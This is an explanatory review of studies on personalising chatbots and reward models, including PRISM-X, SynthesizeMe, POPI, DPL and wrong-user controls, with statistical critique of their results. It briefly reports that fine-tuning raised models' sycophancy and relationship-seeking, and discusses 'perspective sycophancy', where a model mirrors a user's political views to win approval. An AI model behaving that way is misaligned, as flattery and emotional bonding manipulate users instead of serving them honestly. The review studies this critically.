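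## PRISM-X: do people prefer a model tuned to them?

HUMAINE's predictors and the personal reward models all judged existing answers. A developer who personalises a chatbot also needs to know whether people like the answers it writes after learning from their past choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people who had taken part in PRISM about two years earlier. The participants compared a personal model with one trained on everybody's choices, which Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers did not do.

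### Four models side by side

| Model | Training on PRISM | Information about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | None |
| Pooled | Everyone's preference pairs | None |
| Personal | Everyone's preference pairs, labelled with who chose | A learned embedding for that person |
| Prompted | None | Demographics, or a longer written summary, in the prompt |

The generic, pooled and personal models were all versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The prompted model was Llama 3.1 with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters.

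Each participant completed four rounds, one for each of PRISM's three types of conversation and one about her emotional wellbeing. In each round she wrote an opening message, read an anonymous response from each model, and picked her favourite. She then talked to all four models in parallel for at least two minutes. Afterwards she ranked the models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and stated the most she would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

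### Training with and without a name attached

Kirk and colleagues trained the pooled model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO treats a language model's own probabilities as scores. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gave before training, the score is

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

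An answer's score rises when training makes the answer more likely. DPO fits these scores to the recorded choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant $\beta$, here 0.5, controls how far the model moves from where it started.

The personal model also receives an embedding for the participant, which takes up ten tokens (word fragments) before her message. Each embedding is a weighted mixture of ten components that all participants share, so only the ten weights are specific to her. This resembles the reward models with personal weights, except that the weights now influence what the model writes.

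For each pair in which participant $u$ preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, training minimises

$$-\alpha\log\sigma\big(s_u(x,y_1)-s_u(x,y_2)\big)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(s_0(x,y_1)-s_0(x,y_2)\big).$$

The score $s_u$ uses her own embedding, and $s_0$ uses a generic one. Kirk and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so both scores count equally.

Suppose training doubles the probability of the answer she picked and halves that of the other when the model uses her embedding. The score difference is $0.5\ln 2 + 0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which gives her actual choice a 67% chance. If the probabilities under the generic embedding haven't changed, that chance is still 50% there, and the loss is $0.5 \times 0.41 + 0.5 \times 0.69 \approx 0.55$. Both terms can fall when most people make the same kind of choice. But if people disagree, their choices push the generic scores in opposite directions, and only the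 personal term can keep falling for everyone.

The difference between the model's answers with a participant's embedding and its answers with the generic one is a kind of personal deviation. But participants never saw answers written with the generic embedding or with another person's. PRISM-X instead compares two separately trained models, which may differ for reasons unrelated to anyone's taste.

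### Most of the gain came from everyone's data

| Measure | Prompted | Generic | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first response | 17.7% | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to generic | 0.80 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Rating, relative to generic (points) | −3.61 | 0 | +4.33 | +5.78 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | −$0.22 | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

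Training on PRISM clearly helped, since the pooled model beat the generic one on every measure in the table even though it had no information about who was using it. Individual data then added 1.46 rating points, about a quarter of the personal model's total gain. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8 points.

Other measures show a similarly small difference. Among participants who picked one of the two fine-tuned models' first responses, 53% picked the personal one. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither this result (p = 0.054) nor the 10-cent difference in payment (p = 0.052) quite reaches statistical significance. In the rankings after full conversations, the difference is not significant (p = 0.31), and the personal model would beat the pooled one in about 51% of direct comparisons. All these measures favor the personal model,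 but they are not independent confirmations because they come from the same people judging the same conversations.

The 1.46 points also depend on how the analysis treats technical failures. In about 7% of conversations, a model failed to respond at some point, and the pooled model failed most often. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points.

| Treatment of failures | Personal model's lead over pooled (points) |
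|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.0 |
| Adjust for first-turn and later failures (main analysis) | 1.5 |
| Drop the failed conversations | 0.9 |
| Drop every round with a failure | 0.7 |
| Drop every participant who met a failure | 0.4 |

Kirk and colleagues describe their main findings as robust to these choices. That is true of both fine-tuned models' lead over the generic one, but the personal model's 0.7-point lead over the pooled model is about the size of its likely standard error. The first-response choices are steadier, with the personal model's odds relative to the pooled model's at about 1.12 both in the main analysis and when we drop every round with a failure. This is the study's best evidence that the personal model had a real but small advantage.

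### What adjusting for length shows

Fine-tuning made answers longer, and people liked longer answers. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons with response length held constant.

| Measure, relative to the generic model | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length | Personal | Personal, adjusted for length |
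|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite first response | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Odds of ranking first | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating (points) | +4.33 | +2.54 | +5.78 | +3.26 |

The personal model kept its lead over the generic one on all three measures, while the pooled model's lead in first-response choices disappeared. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that individual embeddings capture more than a preference for long answers. This result is the strongest evidence in the study for the value of individual data.

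But adjusting for length divided the personal and pooled models' odds of being the favourite by the same factor, about 1.28. The pooled model ended up level with the generic one because it had started lower. The odds ratio between the personal and pooled models stayed at 1.12, so length does not explain the personal model's small advantage in first responses, but the adjustment adds no new evidence of taste. The personal model's advantage shrank on the other two measures: the adjusted odds of ranking first are equal, and the rating gap falls by half, to 0.7 points.

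Adjusting for length can also remove the effect of real personalisation. If an embedding reflected one participant's liking for detail and made the answers she received longer, the adjustment would discount that benefit.

### What a message reveals about its writer

The pooled model isn't told which participant is writing, but it gets her message as input. For example, if people who mention prayer tended to prefer answers that draw on faith, pooled training could teach the model to give them such answers and to give other people secular ones.

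Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be why individual data added so little. If participants returned to the same topics in the same style as two years earlier, the pooled model would already have been partly adapted to them. The 1.46 points would then measure only the benefit of knowing who a person is once the model has her message, and would understate how much people's tastes differ. That benefit is still what matters most to a developer, because a chatbot always has the message. The study does not test this explanation, which would require many people to judge answers to the same message, as they did for Community Alignment's shared prompts.

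Participants could hardly tell which model had learned from them. When Kirk and colleagues asked which first response felt most personalised, the odds relative to the generic model were 1.62 for the personal model and 1.51 for the pooled one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). In 79.4% of cases, people chose the same response they had just picked as their favourite. They may have felt that good answers were personal, or had no other basis for deciding.

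### More of what everyone rewards

Kirk and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised the scores for sycophancy, specificity (concrete advice suited to the question) and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and trying to build an emotional connection). It slightly lowered the score for taking a clear position.

Multiplying each change by its association with ratings gives a rough idea of how much it could have contributed.

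| Trait | Change from fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Possible contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These add up to about 6 points, close to the roughly 7-point gap between the fine-tuned models and the average of the other two. On this estimate, more specific answers account for more of the gain than flattery and friendliness combined. The calculation assumes that the traits cause the ratings, which may be only partly true. Kirk and colleagues found that more sycophantic messages from participants tended to bring more sycophantic responses, and vice versa, so someone who was already enjoying a conversation may have prompted the flattery.

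The personal model scored highest of the four on specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Some of its lead over the pooled model could therefore come from giving everybody slightly more of what most people reward. We would see the same 1.46 points if every participant's embedding had pushed the model in the same direction. Showing participants answers written with someone else's embedding would have tested this.

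Even a personal gain might come partly from flattery. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article about a two-week study of 38 chatbot users, distinguishes excessive agreement from "perspective sycophancy", in which a model mirrors a user's values and political views. A model that learned a participant's politics from her choices could win her approval by mirroring them, and that approval would still be evidence of personal taste. Ratings given after a few minutes don't show whether such answers serve her well over months of use, as Kirk and colleagues stress.

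### Why the prompted models did badly

The prompted model did worse than the generic one, even though it had explicit information about each participant. Half of its versions used only demographics. The others also used the participant's own description of how a chatbot should behave and a profile that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the participant's PRISM conversations. These descriptions took 175 to 581 tokens, compared with 10 for the personal model's embedding.

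Much of the prompted models' poor result came from brevity, as their first responses averaged only 262 characters. With length held constant, their odds of being the favourite relative to the generic model rose from 0.80 to 0.98, and their odds of ranking first rose from 0.80 to 1.00. Their rating deficit shrank from 3.6 points to 2.0.

The larger prompted model scored 6.0 points lower than the smaller one, a bigger difference than the personal model's gain over the generic one. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between versions of the prompted model minimal. That fits the choice between demographics and a summary, which changed ratings by less than a point, but not the effect of model size. If each size served about half of the participants, the smaller prompted model came within about a point of the generic model, which was the same size. The larger model may have scored lower because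 it followed the instruction to answer in around 50 words more closely.

The experiment therefore gives little evidence that descriptions of users do harm, but it showed no benefit from them. A summary may not help if it mostly lists things that nearly everybody wants. Kirk and colleagues warn that they used fairly small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading commercial models.

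### Simulated participants miss the individual

PReF's results on PRISM relied on a language model playing the participants. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by having GPT-4o play each of their own participants, using the participant's demographics and self-described values and preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it talked to the models itself before ranking them.

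The simulated rankings matched the human ones almost perfectly on average, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the four models' overall strengths, but they were much worse at matching individuals. GPT-4o named the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading her conversations and 32.3% of the time after holding its own conversations in her role. Always naming the personal model, the most popular choice, would have been right about a third of the time, as implied by the odds that participants ranked it first. GPT-4o therefore did no better than this when it played the participant through a whole conversation.

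The order of the models also badly skewed GPT-4o's rankings. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed one 7.2% of the time. People ranked them best 24.1% and 28.6% of the time, respectively. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it put the pooled model ahead of the personal one overall, so a simulation would have been a poor way to detect a difference this small.

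Participants' ratings and rankings, both given straight after the same conversations, implied the same favourite in only 68.8% of rounds. This much inconsistency makes a small advantage from personal tuning hard to detect, even with 530 participants.

### Old choices and short answers

The personal embeddings came from choices that participants had made in 2023. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written then about how a chatbot should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, although nearly half edited it when invited to. Everyday choices can change even when broad principles don't, and 76% of participants were now using language models more often. If individual tastes drift in different directions, old data will weaken the personal part more than the shared part, so fresh choices might have produced a larger gain. Any taste that still helped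 after two years, though, must have recurred.

Both studies also limited the length of responses, which restricted the preferences people could express. The original PRISM models were instructed to stay under 50 words, and the PRISM-X models to write around 50. Someone who likes long, carefully structured explanations had little opportunity to show it in 2023, and her personal model had little room to provide them in 2025. The limits may also make the preference for length look more universal than it is, since almost anyone might want a little more than 50 words.

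Limited training may have been another constraint. PRISM supplied little data per person, and training used each preference pair only once, so a participant's ten weights were updated few times from their starting values. A larger model with more data might learn finer distinctions between people.

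## Written profiles that describe what most people want

A developer can also describe a user in words instead of numerical weights. The user can read and correct such a profile, and any language model can use it, including commercial ones that outsiders can't retrain. But written summaries didn't help in PRISM-X, possibly because language models tend to fill them with things nearly everybody wants.

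### From a few choices to a profile

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describe a method for users who have made only about 5 to 15 choices. It uses some of the choices to write a profile, which they call a persona, and the rest as validation choices to check it. SynthesizeMe has four steps:

1. A language model reads a prompt and two answers, without knowing anything about the user or which answer she picked. It guesses her pick and explains the guess. SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the guess is wrong.
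2. SynthesizeMe repeats this ten times with random subsets of the user's choices, which produces ten sets of explanations. It shows each set to the model, counts how many validation choices the model then predicts correctly, and keeps the best set.
3. The model turns the best set into a persona. Ryan and colleagues used PRISM participants' data to tune the instructions for this step automatically.
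4. SynthesizeMe runs the first two steps again, but now the model can read the persona as it guesses. This selects the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The final prompt gives a language model the persona and the selected examples, which it uses to predict a new choice. An explanation in the first step might be that the baker picked the answer listing five causes because she wants thorough, practical help. That guess is sensible, but it would be equally sensible for most other people who picked the same answer.

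### Why a generic profile passes the check

The first step already favours shared preferences, because a model that knows nothing about the user can only guess what people in general would pick. Suppose a user picks the more popular answer in seven of ten pairs, and the model guesses the more popular answer 80% of the time. On average, it will correctly guess 5.6 of her seven popular picks but only 0.6 of her three unpopular ones. Her unpopular picks therefore supply only about 10% of the explanations that are kept, although they make up 30% of her choices. The effect should be weaker on Ryan and colleagues' own test data, where a model without user information guessed only slightly better than chance.

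The validation choices don't solve this problem. A user who agrees with most people in her first ten choices will usually agree with them in the next five, so a profile that says she "prefers clear, accurate answers" will predict those too. Even if the model predicts better with the profile than without it, the improvement can come from shared preferences. If the model tends to undervalue thorough answers, telling it that this user likes them will improve its predictions for her and for most other users.

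With so few validation choices, a set of explanations can also score well by luck. Suppose there are five choices and none of the ten sets helps, so the model guesses at random. Each set has a 19% chance of getting at least four of the five right. If the sets' errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the ten will do so.

An explanation of a user's choice can sound convincing without being the real reason for it. Someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may want vegetarian food, more enthusiasm or fewer words. Language models can also give a good reason for whichever answer the user picked. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), who use the pizza example in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, asked nine language models to describe people who would prefer the winning answer in a pair and people who would prefer the losing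 one. GPT-4o then judged which answer each described person would pick. For descriptions by the largest Llama model, it chose the intended answer 91% of the time, and its accuracy was only six points lower for losing answers than for winning ones.

### The same few reasons for everyone

The reasons that language models give for people's choices are quite repetitive. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* used GPT-4o to list preferences that could explain each of 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. The most common were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). Most choices had two preferences listed, so clarity, thoroughness and accuracy probably make up more than half of the total.

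GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. The paper describes this as 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but the researchers pooled everyone's choices without comparing individuals. The 21 categories could cover every label even if all users had identical tastes.

The researchers also asked 50 people why somebody else had picked an answer. More than 70% of their responses included GPT-4o's reason, and only 8% included "other reason(s)". This shows that GPT-4o's reasons make sense to strangers, but we still don't know whether they were the choosers' own.

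SynthesizeMe's personas repeat many of the same themes. When Ryan and colleagues grouped the personas of Chatbot Arena users, the largest groups were "Analytical Depth" (93 personas), "Structured Information" (82), "Curious Learner" (79) and "Accuracy and Precision" (73). Their benchmark has 131 Chatbot Arena users, so if they grouped one persona per user, about 71% of users are described as caring about analytical depth. Ryan and colleagues call the groups fairly diverse, and some of the smaller ones do look distinctive, such as the eight personas that mention humour and the eight that mention social or environmental concerns.

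They also compared the personas with what PRISM participants had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a persona and a statement were a strong match. For personas written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it found a match 56.1% of the time when the persona and statement came from the same participant, and 46 to 47% of the time when they came from different participants. The difference is statistically significant, so the personas do contain some information about the individual, but most of the matches would have occurred with another participant's persona too.

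### SynthesizeMe against models that don't know the user

Ryan and colleagues tested their method on real choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept only users with at least five preference pairs, prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. The table shows results for the model with 70 billion parameters.

| Information used | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
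|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with the persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with selected examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with both | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Population model (reward model trained on everyone's choices) | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same kind of reward model, trained and tested with personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The personas did not help the judge, either alone or when added to examples of the user's past choices. All of the gain came from the examples, which improved accuracy by 3.4 points on PRISM, where the 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.25 points. Some of this gain could still come from general knowledge, because anyone's past choices help show a language model what people like.

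Personas were more useful to a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters. When Ryan and colleagues gave it the persona-writing instructions they had tuned with the larger model, a persona alone raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.0% on PRISM. We can't tell how much of this gain comes from capturing each user's own taste, because tuning favours instructions that produce useful personas for many users, and instructions can do that by producing personas that describe what most users want.

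The population model beat every version of the judge, by almost 10 points on Chatbot Arena. Adding personas to a reward model improved it in three of six comparisons across model sizes and datasets, but always by less than the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for language-model judges. Their test may understate what a reward model could learn from personas, because most users had too little data to create a persona. Only 4,169 of the 23,025 Chatbot Arena training examples included one, compared with 25,878 of 43,532 on PRISM.

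SynthesizeMe also improved judges from other companies in 12 of 14 comparisons. The exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, which already had the highest accuracy without user information (67.3% and 68.1%). Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained these models on public Chatbot Arena data. If so, training had already fitted the models to what Chatbot Arena users tend to like, and SynthesizeMe had less to add. This would fit with part of its benefit elsewhere coming from shared preferences, although both Gemini models still gained between one and two points on PRISM.

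### One model with and without a persona summary

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of SynthesizeMe on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered them and another that avoided them. A model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

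Ma and colleagues trained the model with and without a persona summary, keeping everything else the same.

| Topic | 3B model, no summary | 3B model, summary | 8B model, no summary | 8B model, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 67.8% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 70.1% | 67.6% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Society and culture | 70.0% | 67.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |

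The summary lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons. Other methods did better with the 8-billion-parameter model. Across all five methods, information about the user helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with that model, but in only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter model.

These results are weak evidence about SynthesizeMe as Ryan and colleagues designed it, because the training summaries described the questions a user had asked rather than the answers she had picked. The reward model also received each summary as an embedding, and there were no past choices to use as examples.

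The benchmark also shows that general preferences can explain much of the data, even when it is meant to be personal. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 72 to 76% of the time with no information about the user, and 98 to 99% of the time when given the list of what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues explain that personal requirements partly overlap with "universal preference heuristics", such as clear structure and practical advice.

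The answers probably helped as well. Ma and colleagues say that the two answers in a pair are equally good apart from the personal requirements, but their human raters scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. A model that picks answers only by helpfulness would therefore often be right.

### Training a summariser to be specific

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, studied a language model's summaries of users before and after training it to write them. One of their datasets, ELIX, has simulated users at five levels of education who want scientific explanations suited to their level. The model sees four preference pairs from a user and writes a summary. The table shows excerpts from these summaries.

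| Simulated user | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Child in elementary school | "formal and structured language" | "child-centric language and simple definitions" |
| Teenager in high school | "more detailed explanations" | "Informal, casual tone" |
| Young adult in college | "Clear and concise explanations" | "Professional tone, but approachable and conversational" |
| Expert | "a more formal and structured format" | "technical accuracy and technical jargon" |

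Before training, the summaries for a child and an expert both recommend formality and structure, the opposite of what the child wants. After training, the summaries distinguish the younger users from the older ones, although those for the college student and the expert still overlap a good deal.

POPI trains the summariser by rewarding it for summaries that help predict choices. For each user, the summariser writes eight different summaries. A second language model, the generator, then scores the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ much as in DPO, except that an answer's score rises when the summary $z$ makes it more likely. The reward is

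$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x,z)}{\pi(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x,z)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\pi$ is the generator's probability. Training makes the summariser more likely to write summaries like the best of the eight.

On ELIX, a generic summary earns little reward because the users want opposite things. A summary like "formal and structured" that makes the expert's chosen answer more likely would make the child's less likely. The summariser earns more when its summaries identify the type of user.

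GPT-4o was given each simulated user's level and compared answers written with a summary to answers written without one. It chose the answer written with a summary 47% of the time before the summarizer was trained and 64% of the time afterward. Training also cut the average summary from 536 tokens to 53. Summaries of 79 tokens from the untrained summarizer did no better than its long ones, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement.

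### When a better summary still isn't personal

POPI's results were weaker where users differed in more complicated ways. The Roleplay dataset simulates users with detailed biographies, such as a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability and likes dark satire. The trained summary for him contained the sentence "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics", which describes a chatbot, not the engineer. Yet across Roleplay, training raised the win rate from 39% to 55% against answers written without a summary. Some of this gain may come from replacing summaries that made answers worse with ones that did no harm.

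AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, includes a test that provides only past choices as information about each user. On this test, the trained summaries predicted 50.2% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues raised this to 52.5% by also training the generator.

The reward can also favour generic summaries. Without a summary, both fractions in the formula equal 1, so the predicted probability is 50% for every pair, even if nearly everyone prefers the same answer. A summary that mentions a common preference can beat this baseline without containing anything specific to the rater.

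We can see why from the way Chen and colleagues split up the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{generator error} + \text{constant} - I(\text{choice};\, z \mid x).$$

The last term is the information that the summary adds about the user's choice once we know the prompt and the two answers. It is zero if every user gets the same summary. But that summary can still reduce the generator error, which measures how far the generator's predictions are from people's actual preferences. For example, "Prefers accurate answers" could reduce the error of a generator that gives too little weight to accuracy. The risk of such generic summaries is small on ELIX, where the users were built to disagree, but it would be larger with real users who agree about most things.

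### Comparing a user with other people

*Measuring What Makes You Unique* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Difference-Aware Personalization Learning (DPL), a method that helps a language model write Amazon reviews in a particular user's style. DPL gives the summariser other people's data so that it can describe how the user differs from them.

If a user has reviewed *Aquaman*, DPL collects other people's reviews of the film and sorts them with hers into five groups by similarity. It takes the most central review from each of the four groups that don't include hers. A language model then describes how her review differs from those four in writing style, emotional tone and content. DPL repeats this for eight of her past reviews and summarises the differences together with those reviews. Each comparison uses reviews of the same item, so differences between items can't be mistaken for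 differences between people.

Qiu and colleagues compared the generated reviews with the ones users wrote. The table shows word-overlap scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reviews of | No user information | Ordinary summary of past reviews | DPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and TV | 0.228 | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| Music | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.307 |
| Books | 0.271 | 0.318 | 0.332 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the user's own reviews. Comparing them with other people's adds a smaller but consistent gain. Choosing those other people at random lowered DPL's score for books only slightly, from 0.332 to 0.330. Not telling the model which kinds of difference to look for lowered it more, to 0.324.

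DPL also helped unusual users more than typical ones, as we would hope. But Qiu and colleagues measured the gain against a model with no user information, and an ordinary summary might also help unusual users more.

It is unclear how well DPL would work with preference pairs. A review contains many sentences in the user's own words, while a choice between two answers shows only which one the user picked. DPL also needs other people's responses to the same items, which Community Alignment's shared prompts provide but most of PRISM does not.

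### Keeping only the surprising choices

A developer could replace the other people with a population model, use it to predict each of the user's choices, and show the summariser only the pairs where she picked the less popular answer. Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that this could produce more distinctive profiles. Three PhD students judged that descriptions of people who would prefer losing answers were plausible but applied to fewer users.

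In the following invented example, a rater makes ten choices. The fourth column is the population model's estimate of how often a typical rater picks the popular answer.

| Pair | Popular answer | Other answer | Typical rater picks the popular answer | Our rater's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Contains an error | 90% | Popular |
| 2 | Clear | Confusing | 85% | Popular |
| 3 | On topic | Off topic | 90% | Popular |
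| 4 | Specific | Vague | 80% | Popular |
| 5 | Up to date | Outdated | 80% | Popular |
| 6 | Well organised | Rambling | 75% | Popular |
| 7 | Complete | Leaves out a step | 70% | Popular |
| 8 | Long | Short | 60% | Other |
| 9 | Long, with a list | Short | 70% | Other |
| 10 | Long and friendly | Short and plain | 65% | Other |

Given all ten choices, a language model would probably write "prefers clear, accurate and complete answers". Given only the last three, it would write "prefers short answers". The second profile is more distinctive, but a chatbot should not follow it on its own, because in pair 7 the rater chose a complete answer over one that left out a step. She may like brevity more than most people do, so the profile should adjust the population model's predictions rather than replace them.

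We can't be confident of even that much, because three surprising choices out of ten are not unusual. A rater who has no personal taste and picks the popular answer as often as the table predicts will still pick the other answer 2.35 times on average, and three or more times in 43% of cases.

All three surprising choices were for the short answer, which is more telling. A typical rater would choose this way only 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.35 ≈ 4% of the time. But this is a fair test only if we decided to look at length before seeing her choices, and a language model can look for anything the choices have in common. If the answers differ at random in five ways, such as length, friendliness and use of lists, three unrelated choices will all go in the same direction on at least one of them 76% of the time.

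Hiding the unsurprising choices also creates a bias. Suppose a rater with no personal taste sees ten pairs in which 75% of people pick the longer answer. Because of noise, she will pick the shorter answer two or three times on average, and a summariser that sees only those choices will describe her as preferring short answers. Since 94% of such raters would pick the shorter answer at least once, nearly every profile would mention this preference, and the profiles would be generic again.

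It would be better to show the summariser all the choices, along with how often a typical rater would make each one. The rater in the table picked the short answer in all three pairs that differed in length, while we would expect a typical rater to pick it in about one. The rater in the second example picked it two or three times, as we would expect of a typical rater in that example, so her profile should not mention length.

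The profile should also allow for uncertainty, as shrinkage does for numerical estimates. Suppose one rater in five likes brevity enough to pick the short answer 70% of the time in pairs 8 to 10, and everybody else behaves like the typical rater. If a rater picks the short answer in all three pairs, the probability that the rater likes brevity rises from 20% to 67%. A profile that states this preference as a fact would be wrong for about a third of such raters.

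None of the studies above tested this remedy. DPL comes closest, but it compares a user's reviews with other people's reviews rather than comparing the user's choices with a population model's predictions.

Developers could reduce the problem of noise by training one summariser on many users, as POPI does. They would need to change the reward to measure how much a summary improves on a population model, instead of on a generator with no summary. A good population model already predicts that most people prefer accurate answers, so a summary that mentions accuracy would get almost no reward. A summary based on noise might get a reward for one user by luck, but over thousands of users the summariser would learn which surprising choices tend to recur.

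## Replacing one user's profile with another's

If a profile describes only what nearly everyone wants, another user's profile should predict a user's choices about as well as her own. The wrong-user control tests this by replacing her profile with another user's and measuring how much accuracy on her held-out choices falls. Eldagla and colleagues did this with reward directions, and the control works equally well with written profiles and lists of past choices.

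The control shows more when the researcher also makes predictions with no profile at all. If $A$ is accuracy, the total gain from a profile then splits into a generic and a personal part:

$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{stranger}} - A_{\text{none}})}_{\text{generic}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{stranger}})}_{\text{personal}}.$$

The table applies this to three invented profiles, each of which raises accuracy from 60% to 66%.

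| Kind of profile | No profile | Stranger's | User's own | Generic part | Personal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 60% | 64% | 66% | +4 | +2 |
| Entirely generic | 60% | 66% | 66% | +6 | 0 |
| Misleading for other people | 60% | 55% | 66% | −5 | +11 |

Any user's profile would have produced four of the six points gained with the mixed profile, perhaps because the model learns from it that people like thorough answers. With the last profile, as with P-GenRM on PRISM, a stranger's profile is worse than none, so swapping profiles lowers the score by 11 points even though the user's own profile adds only six.

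When the personal part of a profile is small, detecting it takes many choices. If the two profiles give different predictions on a fifth of choices, a two-point difference in accuracy reaches two standard errors only after about 2,000 choices. The control is therefore more informative about a group of users than about any one of them.

### The stranger asks about other things

Another user's history usually differs in subject as well as in taste. Suppose we replace our baker's history of bread questions with a programmer's history. Predictions about the baker's next bread question may get worse only because the model has lost its examples of answers about baking. Another baker's history might have worked just as well, even if that baker had different tastes.

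*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the drop comes from subject matter. Its main task, taken from the public LaMP collection of personalised tasks, involves no preferences. A language model sorts news articles into 15 categories, with six articles from the user's history as background. The researchers trained the model with users' own histories, then tested it without further training on control histories that were increasingly similar in content to the user's own.

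The mildest replacement gave each user the history of a similar user, with pairs chosen so that the histories matched as closely as possible overall. The researchers also built composite histories from other users' articles, choosing six whose average embedding was close to that of the user's own six. In the strictest version, each replacement article also had the same category as the original. They also trained a separate model without any histories.

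| History supplied | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history (points) |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | |
| Composite, matched on content and category | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite, matched on content | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| Similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, hidden only at test time | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

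Swapping in a random user's history lowers performance by 10.1 points, but having the right history improves it by only 2.3 points over a model that learned to work without one, so most of the drop is harm from an unsuitable history. Hiding the history only at test time lowers performance by 4.8 points, which also overstates the history's value because the model has learned to rely on it.

Subject matter explains most of the drop from swapping profiles. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the six category names, without any article text, using the user's own categories instead of a random user's improved results by 8.7 points, or 86% of the full drop. The user's own history also helped almost exclusively on articles whose category appeared in it. Compared with hiding the history, showing it improved results by 9.7 points on those articles and worsened them by 0.7 points on the rest.

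With the strictest composite as the stranger, the 2.3-point gain splits into about 1.4 generic points and 0.9 personal ones. The personal part is uncertain. One method gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, and another, which relies on just three training runs, gives −0.3 to 2.1.

Matching can also remove personal differences from the comparison. A journalist who always writes about politics differs from one who writes about sport, and a composite with the same mix of categories as hers shares that difference. People who ask chatbots about baking may likewise share some tastes in answers, which matching by topic would hide. Replacing a user's profile with a random stranger's therefore tends to overstate how personal the profile is, while using a closely matched user's may understate it.

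### Recognising a familiar user

Nearly all 323 test users in the news task also appeared in the training data. A model could learn during training which categories each user's articles usually fall into, then use the history only to recognise the user. Always guessing a user's most common category from the training data is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for guessing the most common category overall.

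Romanova and colleagues therefore trained models on half of the users and tested them on both halves. The table shows how many points the user's own history led by, with 95% intervals.

| Replacement history | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
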